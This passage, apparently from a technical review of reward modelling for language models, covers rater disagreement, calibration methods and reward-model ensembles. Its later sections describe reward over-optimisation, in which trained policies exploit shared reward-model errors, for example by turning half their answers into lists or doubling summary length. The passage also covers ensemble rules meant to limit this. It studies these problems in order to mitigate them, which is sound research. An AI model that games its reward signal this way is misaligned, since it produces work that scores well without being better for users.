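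Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models on every rater's label to predict a distribution of rewards for each response. Given one random pair that raters disagreed on and one they agreed on, these models were 16 percentage points more likely to identify which was which. But without repeated labels from the same raters, the predicted spread still mixes lasting differences between raters with momentary doubt.

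Forced choices can also hide how many responses people would accept. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark responses as acceptable or not, with no limit on how many they could accept. The researchers chose 107 prompts on which cultural background might matter and showed each prompt, with three responses, to three people. They illustrate the problem with the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

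On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two of the three people accepted each of two or more responses. Chua and colleagues call the extra responses a "hidden consensus" that picking a single winner would discard. But if participants had accepted responses at random at their overall rate of 65%, about 80% of prompts would have passed the same test. On 23 prompts, two or more responses received unanimous approval, compared with about 20 expected by chance.

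Chua and colleagues argue that participants weren't accepting responses at random. They show that participants who accepted more responses agreed with the majority about as often as those who accepted fewer. The participants' written reasons are better evidence. For example, on a question about using Malay in a private company, all three participants accepted a response with practical advice, and two also accepted one that weighed national identity against business custom.

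In this small study, people accepted more than one response in 70% of their judgements, which a forced choice would have concealed. These data don't measure ties, because someone can accept two responses and still think one is better. A reward model can give both responses a high score, but a developer who uses the scores to select a single answer discards the other.

### What to record, and what it costs

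A data collector can add most of the missing information without relabelling the whole dataset:

| What to record | What it adds | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Every label, with a pseudonym for the rater | Shows which labels share a rater | Almost nothing to collect, but the collector must protect raters' privacy |
| Position of each response on the screen | Exposes a habit of choosing one side | Automatic |
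| Separate buttons for "equally good" and "can't compare" | Measures α and splits it in two | Each abstention means one fewer choice |
| A second judgement by the same rater and one by another rater, on a sample of pairs | Measures average τ | Two extra labels per sampled pair, and raters must return on another day |
| The best of three responses | Can reveal hidden types of rater | One more response to read, and stronger assumptions |
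| A short written reason | Suggests whether a choice rests on taste or a mistake | Writing time on every label that needs one |

A pseudonym for each rater should come first, because both repeat comparisons by the same rater and rater-reliability models depend on it. Some collectors have individual raters' labels but don't publish them. Only combined labels were public for MultiPref and HelpSteer2 until Zhang and colleagues released the individual ones. The public version of HelpSteer2 also left out pairs with high disagreement.

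Repeat labels add little to the work of collecting a large dataset. Two extra labels on each of 1,000 pairs would add 2% to a collection of 100,000 labels. Separate, equally precise estimates for ten topics would add 20%. The more often raters abstain, the more judgements the developer needs. If they abstain on 35% of pairs, getting the same number of choices takes about 54% more judgements, unless the reward model can also learn from ties.

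Reasons are harder to collect well. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, raters picked a reason from a short list, such as "more accurate" or "more concise", and sharing a reason was only weakly related to agreement between two raters (p = 0.055). The same study found more disagreement among raters who went back and forth between the responses at least twice. Software can log this automatically, which would help a collector choose which pairs to repeat.

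None of these records can show that a lasting preference rests on a false belief. To establish that, the collector has to pay someone to check the facts. The collector could save money by checking only pairs with factual content on which raters disagree and stand by their answers, but this would miss errors that all the raters share.

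## Calibrating predicted preferences

A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often raters make the predicted choices. Among comparisons where it gives the first response a 70% chance of being chosen, raters should choose that response 70% of the time.

A model can predict either the next label or the share of raters who prefer a response, and the two can differ. In the earlier example, where 70% of raters mildly prefer A and 30% strongly prefer B, A wins only 51.7% of the labels. A prediction of 51.7% is right for the next label but about 18 points too low for the share of raters who prefer A. Recording errors have a similar effect, since if everyone prefers A but records the wrong choice 20% of the time, A wins only 80% of the labels. A model fitted to recorded choices is trained to predict the next label. Estimating the share requires repeated judgements from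 the same raters, or an assumption that they always record their real preference.

Calibration is also measured on average over many comparisons. Suppose the first response wins 90% of the time on half the pairs and 50% of the time on the other half. A model that predicts 70% for every pair is calibrated, but it is off by 20 percentage points on each one.

### Measuring calibration error

The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins, such as 80–90%. It then averages the absolute difference between each bin's average prediction and observed win rate, weighting each bin by its number of comparisons. If a bin's average prediction is 88% and raters chose the favored responses 75% of the time, the bin's error is 13 points. *RewardUQ* (2026) counts every comparison in both orders, since an 88% chance for one response is a 12% chance for the other.

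A low calibration error doesn't make a model useful. If each comparison is counted in both orders, a model that always predicts 50% has a calibration error of zero. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) therefore relies mainly on log loss and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Both measures reward predictions that are informative as well as calibrated.

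Chance also produces some calibration error. In a bin of 100 labels with a true win rate of 75%, the observed rate has a standard error of 4.3 points, so even a perfectly calibrated model would appear to be off by about 3.5 points on average. More comparisons reduce this noise, even with one label per pair.

Checking predictions pair by pair takes several labels on each pair. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) prove that the squared error measured against observed vote shares exceeds the true squared error by a constant. For a pair with true share p and n votes, the excess is p(1 − p)/n. With a true share of 75% and four votes, that is 0.047, so a perfect prediction would typically appear to be off by about 22 points. Reducing this to 5 points would take 75 votes per pair. The excess is the same for every model tested on the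 same votes, so developers can still tell which model is better.

### Temperature scaling

The simplest fix is to divide every reward by one number, the temperature T. The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest loss on comparisons held out from training. Suppose the reward model scores one response 2 points above another, which predicts that raters will choose it 88% of the time, but they choose it 75% of the time. The gap should be log(0.75/0.25), or 1.10, so T is 2/1.10, or 1.82.

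Dividing the rewards by T doesn't change rankings or best-of-n choices, but it changes the ideal KL-penalised policy. The factor e^(r/β) becomes e^(r/(Tβ)), as if the KL penalty were 1.82 times as strong. At β = 0.5, the original gap multiplies the odds of the better response by 55, and the corrected gap multiplies them by 9.

*Safety-Flag* (2026) tested temperature scaling on language models that moderate content. Every fitted temperature was above 1, so the models were overconfident, and scaling cut calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Scaling didn't change how cases ranked by confidence, so it didn't help identify those that most needed human review.

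A single temperature can't correct every kind of miscalibration. With T = 1.82, a gap of 4 predicts that raters will choose the higher-scoring response 90% of the time. If they choose it only 80% of the time, perhaps because some of them make mistakes, no single T fits both gaps. Isotonic regression is more flexible because it can fit any step function that never decreases. But as with the flipped labels earlier, the gaps implied by its probabilities may be inconsistent, so that the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C doesn't equal the gap between A and C. In that case, no single score per response can match them all.

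The right correction may also vary by topic. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* recommends separate calibration sets for different kinds of prompt. Separate temperatures for arithmetic and poetry would not change the ranking of responses to each prompt, but the policy would stay closer to the reference model on the topic with the higher temperature.

### Vote shares, graded labels and ties

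Temperature scaling corrects the scale after training. Other methods train with information about the strength of each preference or the quality of each response. In the table, g is the reward gap in favour of the preferred response.

| Method | Loss | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | −t · log σ(g) − (1 − t) · log σ(−g) | A target probability t from several votes or a graded label |
| Margin | −log σ(g − m) | A stated strength m |
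| Scaled loss | −m · log σ(g) | A stated strength m |
| Ratings, then comparisons | Squared error on ratings, then the scaled loss | A rating of each response and a comparison with its strength |
| ResponseRank | −log of the probability of ranking comparisons in order of strength | A signal that orders comparisons by strength |
| Distribution of ratings | −log P(preferred response has the higher rating) | Comparisons, with optional quality labels |

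With soft labels, a 3–1 vote gives t = 0.75 and a best gap of 1.10. A majority label would treat the same vote as a certain win, which has no finite best gap. Iterative Data Smoothing also softens labels, but it uses the model's own predictions instead of votes. Training on all four votes as separate comparisons gives the same average loss as the soft label, so the benefit comes from keeping the minority's votes. Soft labels can still be 0 or 1, because four voters all agree 32% of the time when the true share is 75%.

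In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) extend soft labels to graded answers such as "slightly better". They assume that the average numerical label equals the share of people who prefer the first response. Under this assumption, finer grades make labels less noisy without changing the average loss. For example, if 80% of people prefer the first response, yes-or-no labels have a variance of 0.16, while labels of 0, 0.5 and 1 can have the same average with a variance of 0.06.

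To make the assumption hold, they suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response. This asks raters to predict other people's opinions instead of giving their own. If raters ignored the instruction and everyone slightly preferred the first response, the average label would be 0.75 even though 100% of people preferred that response.

Liu and colleagues tested the idea with labels from a 27-billion-parameter reward model instead of people. They trained two smaller reward models and measured accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs:

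| Labels | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

The labelling model ranked first on RewardBench at the time, and finer labels carry more information from it. Human grades would probably help less. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the log loss barely changed, falling from 0.574 to 0.571 for Llama.

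Ties had a much larger effect on calibration. In a second test, Liu and colleagues kept the number of training pairs at 32,768 and varied the proportion of ties, which they labelled 0.5. Without ties, both models were right on more than 92% of held-out pairs, but their log losses were 1.04 for Llama and 6.48 for Gemma, worse than the 0.69 from always predicting 50%. With 25% ties, the losses fell to 0.33 and 0.60. RewardBench accuracy stayed at about 77% for Llama and rose from 83.2% to 84.9% for Gemma.

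A label of 0.5 treats a tie like an evenly split vote. The Rao–Kupper model keeps them apart by predicting ties explicitly. The first response wins with probability

e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + λ · e^(r₂))

where r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards, and λ is at least 1 and sets how common ties are. If λ is 2 and the rewards are equal, each response wins a third of the time and the rest are ties. Liu and colleagues consider this unnecessary for training a policy, which needs only the general direction of preferences. It would still help a developer who wants to know whether raters disagreed or saw no difference.

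Soft labels may mostly act like a temperature. In *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained 60 small reward models with five losses, using soft labels predicted by another model. Accuracy stayed within one percentage point of training on hard labels. With the Bradley-Terry loss, the average reward gap was 10% smaller than with hard labels when each pair kept its own soft label, and 18% smaller when the researchers shuffled the soft labels among pairs from the same source. The information in the labels therefore affected the size of the gaps much more than the ranking.

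### Margins and ratings

The margin loss, which Meta used in Llama 2, favors a larger reward gap between two responses when the rater stated a stronger preference. This makes the gap harder to interpret as a probability. Suppose raters choose one response 73% of the time. Without a margin, the gap that minimizes the loss is 1, which predicts 73%. If every rater calls their choice "slightly better", with a margin of 1, that gap rises to 1.65, which predicts 84%. If they all say "much better", with a margin of 3, it rises to 3.54, which predicts 97%.

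The scaled loss instead counts a choice of strength 3 as three ordinary choices. If raters on both sides feel equally strongly, this doesn't change the reward gap that minimizes the loss. But if 70% of raters slightly prefer A (strength 1) and 30% think B is much better (strength 3), B gets a weight of 0.9 to A's 0.7, and so the higher reward. The prediction is then calibrated to votes weighted by strength, not to the share of raters who prefer each response.

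Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, compared these losses on the same prompts and responses. Three to five raters scored each response's helpfulness from 0 to 4, then chose the better response and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. The researchers fitted 70-billion-parameter reward models to 6,766 pairs and tested them on RewardBench:

| Training | From the language model | From a model already trained on ratings |
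|---|---|---|
| Ratings only | 93.0% | – |
| Standard Bradley-Terry loss | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Margin loss | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Scaled loss | 92.7% | 93.7% |

Ratings and comparisons seem to carry different information. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, raters still leaned towards one of them 45.5% of the time. Extrapolating the change in weights between the ratings model and the best combined model raised accuracy to 94.1%. The choice of loss mattered less for policies trained directly on the comparisons. On Arena Hard, a set of difficult prompts, the standard, margin and scaled versions of direct preference optimisation scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9.

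These results provide little evidence about how well the model is calibrated when raters disagree. The researchers combined the three most similar labels on each pair, then dropped pairs where those labels were far apart or averaged to about zero. This raised weighted kappa, a measure of agreement between raters, from 0.49 to 0.88, but it removed many of the pairs from which the model could have learned to predict disagreement. Wang and colleagues call the ratings model well calibrated because its scores stay close to the 0–4 scale, which is a weaker property than matching observed frequencies.

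*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) adds a noise scale for each prompt. Its main version uses the loss −log σ((g − m)/q), where a small network predicts q from the prompt. The scale q is the inverse of rater sharpness, so a higher q implies a larger gap for the same win rate. Temperature scaling instead shrinks gaps to match noisy choices.

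Comparisons alone can't determine q. Khorasani and colleagues prove that known margins and the comparisons' exact log-odds can together determine it, provided that no single number per response could account for all the margins. Most prompts have only one pair, so this can't work prompt by prompt, and the network has to generalise between prompts. Khorasani and colleagues acknowledge that the network's q may reflect errors in their fitting procedure as well as rater noise.

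### Ranking comparisons by strength

ResponseRank, from Kaufmann and colleagues, needs to know only which of several preferences is stronger. It groups comparisons for which the strength signal should mean the same thing, such as one rater's response times, and ranks them within the group. For two comparisons with gaps g₁ and g₂, where the first preference is stronger, the model maximises

e^(g₁) / (e^(g₁) + e^(g₂) + 1) × e^(g₂) / (e^(g₂) + 1)

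The first factor increases with g₁, rising from 42% to 67% if g₁ goes from 1 to 2 while g₂ stays at 1. The second factor is the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability. A group with one comparison gives the standard Bradley-Terry loss, so developers can also include comparisons that lack a strength signal.

On MultiPref, with 30 repetitions per method, ranking pairs by how much their four raters agreed raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 points over a standard fit. This ranking also matched the standard fit's accuracy with about 30% fewer pairs. Ranking by stated preference strength gained only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.41), and response times did not help. Raters in this dataset also had to justify their choices and answer other questions, which may have obscured the link between response time and preference strength.

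The successful version needs several votes per pair, as soft labels do. Its baseline used no information about strength, so the test doesn't show whether ranking works better than soft labels from the same votes. With the extra factor, a gap is also no longer simply the log-odds of a choice, so a developer who wants probabilities would need to recalibrate.

### Predicting a distribution of ratings

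*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces each response's single reward with a probability for each of several ratings. The probability that response A beats response B is the chance that a rating drawn from A's distribution is higher than one drawn from B's. Developers can also label responses good, normal or bad, which pushes each distribution towards the matching part of the scale and gives the ratings a consistent meaning across prompts.

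The paper reports accuracy gains of 2.9% to 7.4% over earlier reward models, though some of those used different base models. Adding quality labels changed average benchmark accuracy by less than one point. These benchmarks don't test whether the model predicts vote shares.

A distribution with two peaks can represent disagreement about one response, but the formula treats the two responses' ratings as independent. Suppose half the raters give A the top rating and B the bottom one, and the other half do the reverse. Each response then has an even chance of either rating. The formula gives A and B a 25% chance each of winning and a 50% chance of a tie, although every rater has a clear favourite.

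### A set of rewards that votes like the raters

Halpern and colleagues represent disagreement with several reward functions, each with a weight, and the weights sum to 1. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the functions that score one response higher equals the share of raters who prefer it. In the earlier population, 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C, 35% rank them B, C, A and 5% rank them C, B, A. Three reward functions with those rankings and weights match all three pairwise win rates exactly, which no single Bradley-Terry reward can do.

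Halpern and colleagues prove that a set of reward functions can keep the average squared difference in shares within any error ε if its size is proportional to 1/ε. A random draw of k raters, using their reward functions as the set, shows one way to see this. On a pair with true share p, the share among the drawn raters has variance p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). The average squared error over random draws is therefore at most 1/(4k), so at least one draw has an error no larger than that. Some set of 25 functions thus has an error of at most 0.01, a typical miss of 10 percentage points, however many raters or prompts there are.

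The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the set, since nobody observes raters' full reward functions. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard, even for one prompt with all the vote shares known. Halpern and colleagues therefore build the set one reward model at a time. They fit the first to the vote shares and each later one to the remaining error, readjusting the weights after each addition.

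They trained sets of eight 8-billion-parameter reward models on four datasets, one of which used model-generated scores instead of human votes. On new prompts, two to four models were enough to beat the best possible single reward function whose predictions are all or nothing, and the gains levelled off at around six models.

That baseline is easy to beat. A function that always sides with the majority predicts 100% even when raters split 60–40. Always predicting 50% gives a lower squared error if the average majority share is below 75%, as it is in MultiPref (63%) and HelpSteer2 (74%). The experiment doesn't show that the set predicts vote shares better than the probabilities from one Bradley-Terry model.

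A set is useful because a developer can train a separate policy on each function. The developer could then show users several answers, let them pick a policy, or sample policies in proportion to their weights. But the functions need not correspond to real groups of people, because many different sets match the same vote shares. Even a set that matches the vote shares for every pair may not predict how many people would choose each response as the best of three or more.

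### Correcting for length

A developer who knows that raters favour longer responses can include length in the model of their choices:

log-odds of choosing the first response = reward gap + c · (difference in length)

Suppose that when experts judge two responses equally good in content but one is 100 words longer, raters choose the longer one 60% of the time. The length coefficient c is then 0.41 per 100 words. If a response is 200 words longer than its rival and the fitted gap between them is 1, length accounts for 0.81 of that gap, leaving 0.19.

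The expert judgements are essential because comparisons alone can't show whether raters chose a longer answer for its length or for the useful detail it contained. Correcting for length also makes predictions of raters' choices worse. In the example, the corrected gap predicts that raters will choose the longer response 55% of the time, but they choose it 73% of the time. A developer can use the full formula to check calibration and only the reward gap to train the policy.

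Khorasani and colleagues address a different effect of length. In direct preference optimisation, a response's implied reward is a sum over its tokens, so longer responses can have larger rewards simply because they have more tokens. Dividing by the number of tokens removes this effect, but not raters' preference for length. An 8-billion-parameter policy trained with this change, margins and prompt noise scales beat standard direct preference optimisation in 68% and 65% of comparisons on two sets of prompts, as judged by a reward model, with shorter responses on average. On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the length-corrected win rate rose from 16.4% to 21.6%. Because the method also included margins and noise scales, these comparisons don't isolate the effect of dividing by length.

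A reward model can also seem less sensitive to length only because all its rewards are smaller. Lin and colleagues edited responses to change their length, sentiment or agreement with the user, and found that soft labels made rewards change less. To account for scale, they compared each model with a hard-label model scaled to the same average reward gap. With some combinations of labels and loss, the edits still changed rewards less, which suggests an effect beyond a change of scale.

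### Calibration after policy training

Developers usually calibrate a reward model on responses from earlier language models, then use it on responses from a policy that is changing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* warns that this invalidates the calibration, and *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) says that it can do so. One reason, according to *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), is that a reward model that can't represent human preferences exactly will fit best on the kinds of response that are common in its training data. As the policy's outputs change, a different fit would be best, and training on more data of the old kind would not produce it.

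Selecting for high scores doesn't by itself break calibration. Best-of-n returns more high-scoring responses, but for a given prompt and score, the mix of good and bad responses is the same as in the original model. The same is true of the ideal KL-penalised policy. Problems arise if the calibration data had too few high scores to check calibration there, or if real training produces new kinds of response that earn the same scores but are worse.

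Agnihotri and Kapoor measured calibration during policy training, but for the correctness of mathematical answers rather than for preferences. They turned a language model into a judge that gives the probability that an answer is correct. They calibrated it on 1,024 labelled answers from other models, then used it as the reward for training a 1.7-billion-parameter policy. On 25,600 of the policy's answers, the judge's calibration error was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a judge built on the same underlying model but whose probability came from the next-token prediction. On problems that the policy mostly failed before training, the calibrated judge was overconfident, giving an average probability of 28% when 17% of answers were correct. The judge is their company's product, and the test covers one small policy.

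They say that nobody had measured a reward's calibration on a policy's own outputs during training. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done so for a Bradley-Terry model fitted to human comparisons, so it remains unknown whether calibration on held-out comparisons survives policy training. A basic check would need few new human labels. If a reward model predicts 88% on pairs of the trained policy's responses and the true rate is 75%, the 13-point gap would be about three standard errors with 100 labels.

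## Combining several reward models

Reward models that predict held-out comparisons equally well can score a trained policy's responses very differently. Eisenstein and colleagues call this underspecification. Several reward functions fit the training comparisons about equally well but give different scores to responses unlike those in the data, and a policy learns to produce such responses. Some developers therefore train several models and combine their scores in an ensemble. If only one model scores a response highly, that score is probably a mistake.

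To measure the differences, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, again changing only the seed, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. On held-out comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, the largest reward models were right 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points.

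The reward models differed more when they were used to select summaries. When a 3-billion-parameter model chose the best of 64 summaries, it gave its choices an average score of 2.88, compared with 0.67 for random summaries. Models with the same pretraining gave those choices 2.63, and models with different pretraining gave them 2.35, so about a quarter of the apparent gain disappeared under differently pretrained models. When choosing from 16 summaries, two models with different pretraining picked the same one only 40% of the time, compared with 57% for two models with the same pretraining. Reinforcement learning lowered agreement further, especially with a weak KL penalty.

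Accuracy on held-out data isn't enough to identify which reward models will be over-optimised. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, found that the model with the highest held-out loss in a set of five was not over-optimised in best-of-n sampling, while others with lower losses were.

### Four ways to combine scores

The simplest rule takes the mean of the models' scores. Other rules take the median, take the minimum, or subtract the standard deviation across models from the mean. The table applies all four to invented scores from five models:

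| Response | Five scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean minus deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decent | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Poor, but one model overrates it | 0.5, 0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 5.0 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Excellent, but one model underrates it | 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, −1.0 | 1.4 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.2 |
| Poor, but every model overrates it | 3.0, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

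The mean lets independent errors partly cancel, but one very high score can still pull a poor response above a decent one. The median ignores a few extreme scores in either direction. The minimum prevents a response from winning on an inflated score as long as at least one model doesn't overrate it, at the price of giving every model a veto over good responses. Subtracting the deviation penalises any response on which the models disagree, including the excellent one. No rule helps with the last response. (The minimum and median also need the models to share a zero on each prompt, as explained earlier.)

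Coste and colleagues subtract λ times the variance from the mean reward, rather than a multiple of the standard deviation. Doubling every reward doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so the same λ gives a relatively larger penalty for reward models that put larger gaps between responses.

### How much averaging can remove

Suppose that each of K models makes errors with variance v, and that the errors of any two models have correlation c. The variance of the mean error adds up K variances and K(K − 1) covariances and divides by K²:

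(K · v + K(K − 1) · c · v) / K² = v · (c + (1 − c)/K)

Adding models shrinks only the second term. The table shows how much of one model's error variance remains:

| Correlation c | 2 models | 5 models | 20 models | Unlimited models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 44% | 34% | 30% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 68% | 62% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 92% | 91% | 90% |

With a correlation of 0.6, averaging five models leaves 68% of the variance, and no number of models leaves less than 60%. Those five models reduce variance about as much as 1.5 independent ones would. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, similarly estimated that four real evaluators were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

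The formula applies to errors that vary around an average of zero. If every model also overrates lists by one point, their mean does too, however many models it includes.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for averaging reward models. It bounds the difference in expected reward between two trained policies by the distance between their reward functions, measured on the starting model's responses. The closer an ensemble's mean is to the gold reward, the tighter this bound, but averaging helps only to the extent that the models' errors cancel.

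### Random errors and cautious rules

Coste and colleagues ran the first systematic test of ensembles against over-optimisation in language models. A 1.4-billion-parameter language model generated pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled the pairs. In one version of the data, the researchers deliberately mislabelled 25% of the pairs. They fitted five reward models to the same data, mostly with 44 million parameters each. The five had the same pretraining and differed only in the starting weights of the scalar head and the order of the data.

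They then chose the best of up to 12,500 responses. With correct labels, the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty each raised the final gold score by about 30% over the average single model, and none over-optimised. With 25% of the labels wrong, the improvement reached about 75%, and only the mean over-optimised.

The percentages depend on where the gold model's zero lies, which is arbitrary, so win rates are easier to interpret. With wrong labels and 12,500 responses, each of the three rules beat the single models in about 58% of comparisons. The cautious rules prevented the late decline, but at 12,500 responses they won barely more often than the mean did.

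Under PPO, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 did, with no visible loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the gold score. The variance across the five models helps explain the difference. During PPO with wrong labels, the variance rose about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, but only about 20% when the reward included a variance penalty. The policy trained on the mean was moving towards responses that some of the models overrated.

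The advantage persisted with reward models of 1.3 billion parameters. After PPO, the variance-penalised ensemble beat single models of that size in 63% of comparisons, and the ensemble mean beat them in 56%. Ensembles of four or five models gave most of the benefit.

### Errors that every model shares

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion with human comparisons. They built ensembles of five models that differed either in pretraining or only in fine-tuning. The next table shows how often the best of 64 summaries beat one from the starting model, according to a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons:

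| Rule | Different pretraining | Different fine-tuning only |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 90.0% | 87.3% |
| Mean minus deviation | 89.5% | 87.2% |
| Median | 88.9% | 86.7% |
| Minimum | 88.3% | 86.8% |

Single reward models had a win rate of 85.3%, and every ensemble did better. Using ensemble members with different pretraining helped more than any choice of rule for combining their scores. For the smallest models, the more cautious rule of subtracting the standard deviation from the mean score did slightly better than using the mean alone, with a win rate of 73.1% compared with 72.1%.

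Different pretraining mattered more in reinforcement learning, which moves the policy much further than best-of-n. This table gives the larger model's average reward for dialogue policies trained on the smallest reward models, using the mean rule for the ensembles:

| KL penalty | Single models | Different fine-tuning only | Different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
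| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

Even the best ensemble got worse when the penalty fell from 0.05 to 0.025. The policies also picked up habits that could not be seen in the rewards. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses were lists, so raters had no clear preference for them. After training, about half of the policy's responses were lists, both with the ensemble and with three of its five members used alone. Summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they copied from the original post. When the researchers instead rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, which reduces the opportunities for error.

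Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles capture uncertainty well for examples near the boundary between good and bad, but underestimate it for examples far from the training data, where every model extrapolates in the same direction. Suppose five models add 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50 to the reward for each item in a list. At ten items, their scores differ by up to 2 points, ten times as much as at one item. But the lowest score has also risen by 3 points, and the mean minus the standard deviation by 3.3, so the policy can still increase its reward under every rule by adding items.

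### Why the two papers reach different conclusions

Coste and colleagues added error mainly through random mislabelling, which has no consistent pattern for all five models to learn. Human comparisons can contain such patterns, for example if raters slightly prefer longer summaries. An ensemble is better suited to correcting random errors than consistent ones, which probably explains why cautious rules helped Coste and colleagues more.

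The two papers also measured quality differently. Coste and colleagues used the gold model that had produced the labels. If that model scored lists too highly, a policy that wrote nothing but lists would appear to do well. The larger reward model in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments had a similar weakness, since it learned from the same comparisons as the ensembles. They therefore also used PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on those comparisons, to judge which responses were better. Its judgements showed more over-optimisation in reinforcement learning than the larger reward model's scores did. Eisenstein and colleagues found the lists and the copying by looking for these patterns in the policies' outputs.

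Eisenstein and colleagues also trained a separate policy roughly to convergence at each strength of KL penalty, whereas Coste and colleagues tracked reward and KL during training. A policy partway through training may not yet have reached the highest reward available at its distance from the starting model. However, Coste and colleagues' ensembles remained stable in a longer run of 10,000 steps.

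The type of ensemble does not explain why the two papers reach different conclusions. All of Coste and colleagues' models shared their pretraining, while Eisenstein and colleagues also tested more diverse ensembles, whose members were pretrained separately, and these still failed. The papers' results are more alike than their conclusions suggest, because both found that ensembles beat single models and that PPO could still over-optimise against an ensemble.

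### Cheaper versions

Five separate reward models cost five times as much to run as one. Researchers have tried to keep some of the diversity for less:

| Type of ensemble | What differs between members | Cost of a score | Rules available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pretraining | Everything the random seeds affect | One full run per member | All |
| Separate fine-tuning | Fine-tuned weights | One full run per member | All |
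| Low-rank adapters | Small corrections to shared weights | Usually one run per member, but little storage | All |
| Shared backbone | The scalar head | About one run | All |
| Averaged weights | Fine-tuned weights, before merging | One run | Approximately the mean |
| Merged experts | Parts of the network, before merging | One run | Approximately a weighted mean |

In a shared-backbone ensemble, several heads each compute a scalar score from the same internal representation. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten heads on Gemma-2B, a small language model, with a total of only 20,480 trainable parameters. Although all ten were trained on the same data, the variance of their scores for a response averaged above 4.

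The variance is in the score of a single response, so it includes each head's prompt offset. As explained earlier, that offset depends on the head's arbitrary starting weights. It could account for much of the spread, so the heads may still choose the same responses. Comparing the heads' reward gaps between responses to the same prompt would remove the offset.

A low-rank adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to each of a network's large weight matrices, and training changes only the thin ones. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-8 adapter has about 66,000 numbers to train, compared with 17 million in the full matrix. Separate adapters let each ensemble member form its own internal summaries. *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) cites an earlier comparison that found ensembles of adapters more effective against reward hacking than ensembles of heads.

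Several reward models can be combined into one by averaging their weights. WARM, a 2024 method, fine-tunes the models under different conditions, averages their weights and runs only the resulting network. Its score approximates the mean of the individual models' scores if scores change almost linearly with the weights. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) finds that averaging weights and averaging outputs can give nearly identical results once training reaches a stage where the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights stays constant.

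Averaging weights can fail badly when the networks don't share a starting point. For example, a network that multiplies its input by two weights in turn will multiply it by 4 if both weights are 2 or if both are −2, but averaging those two versions makes both weights 0, so the output is always 0. *Rewarded soups* (2023), which averages policies instead of reward models, relies on starting them all from the same good pretrained network. The models that did best in Eisenstein and colleagues' tests had different pretraining, so their weights can't simply be averaged. A merged network also gives only one score, so a developer can no longer take the minimum of several scores or measure disagreement between models.

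Fu and Xue train a single reward model with diverse parts, then merge those parts. They start with a language model already trained to follow instructions and make eight copies, called "experts", of each feed-forward layer, which processes one token at a time. One expert handles every token and has a fixed weight of 0.75. A router chooses two, four or six of the other seven for each token, and these share the remaining 0.25. After training the model on comparisons, they merge the eight experts back into one layer by taking a weighted average, keeping the shared expert's weight at 0.75 and learning the others' weights from 1,000 comparisons.

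The merged model runs as fast as an ordinary one, while an ensemble of four takes about four times as long. Training takes two hours, compared with one for a single model and four for the ensemble. In PPO with a 1.1-billion-parameter base model, the versions trained with four or six active experts generally earned higher gold scores than WARM and than ensembles that used the mean, the minimum or a variance penalty. The gold score still fell after its peak.

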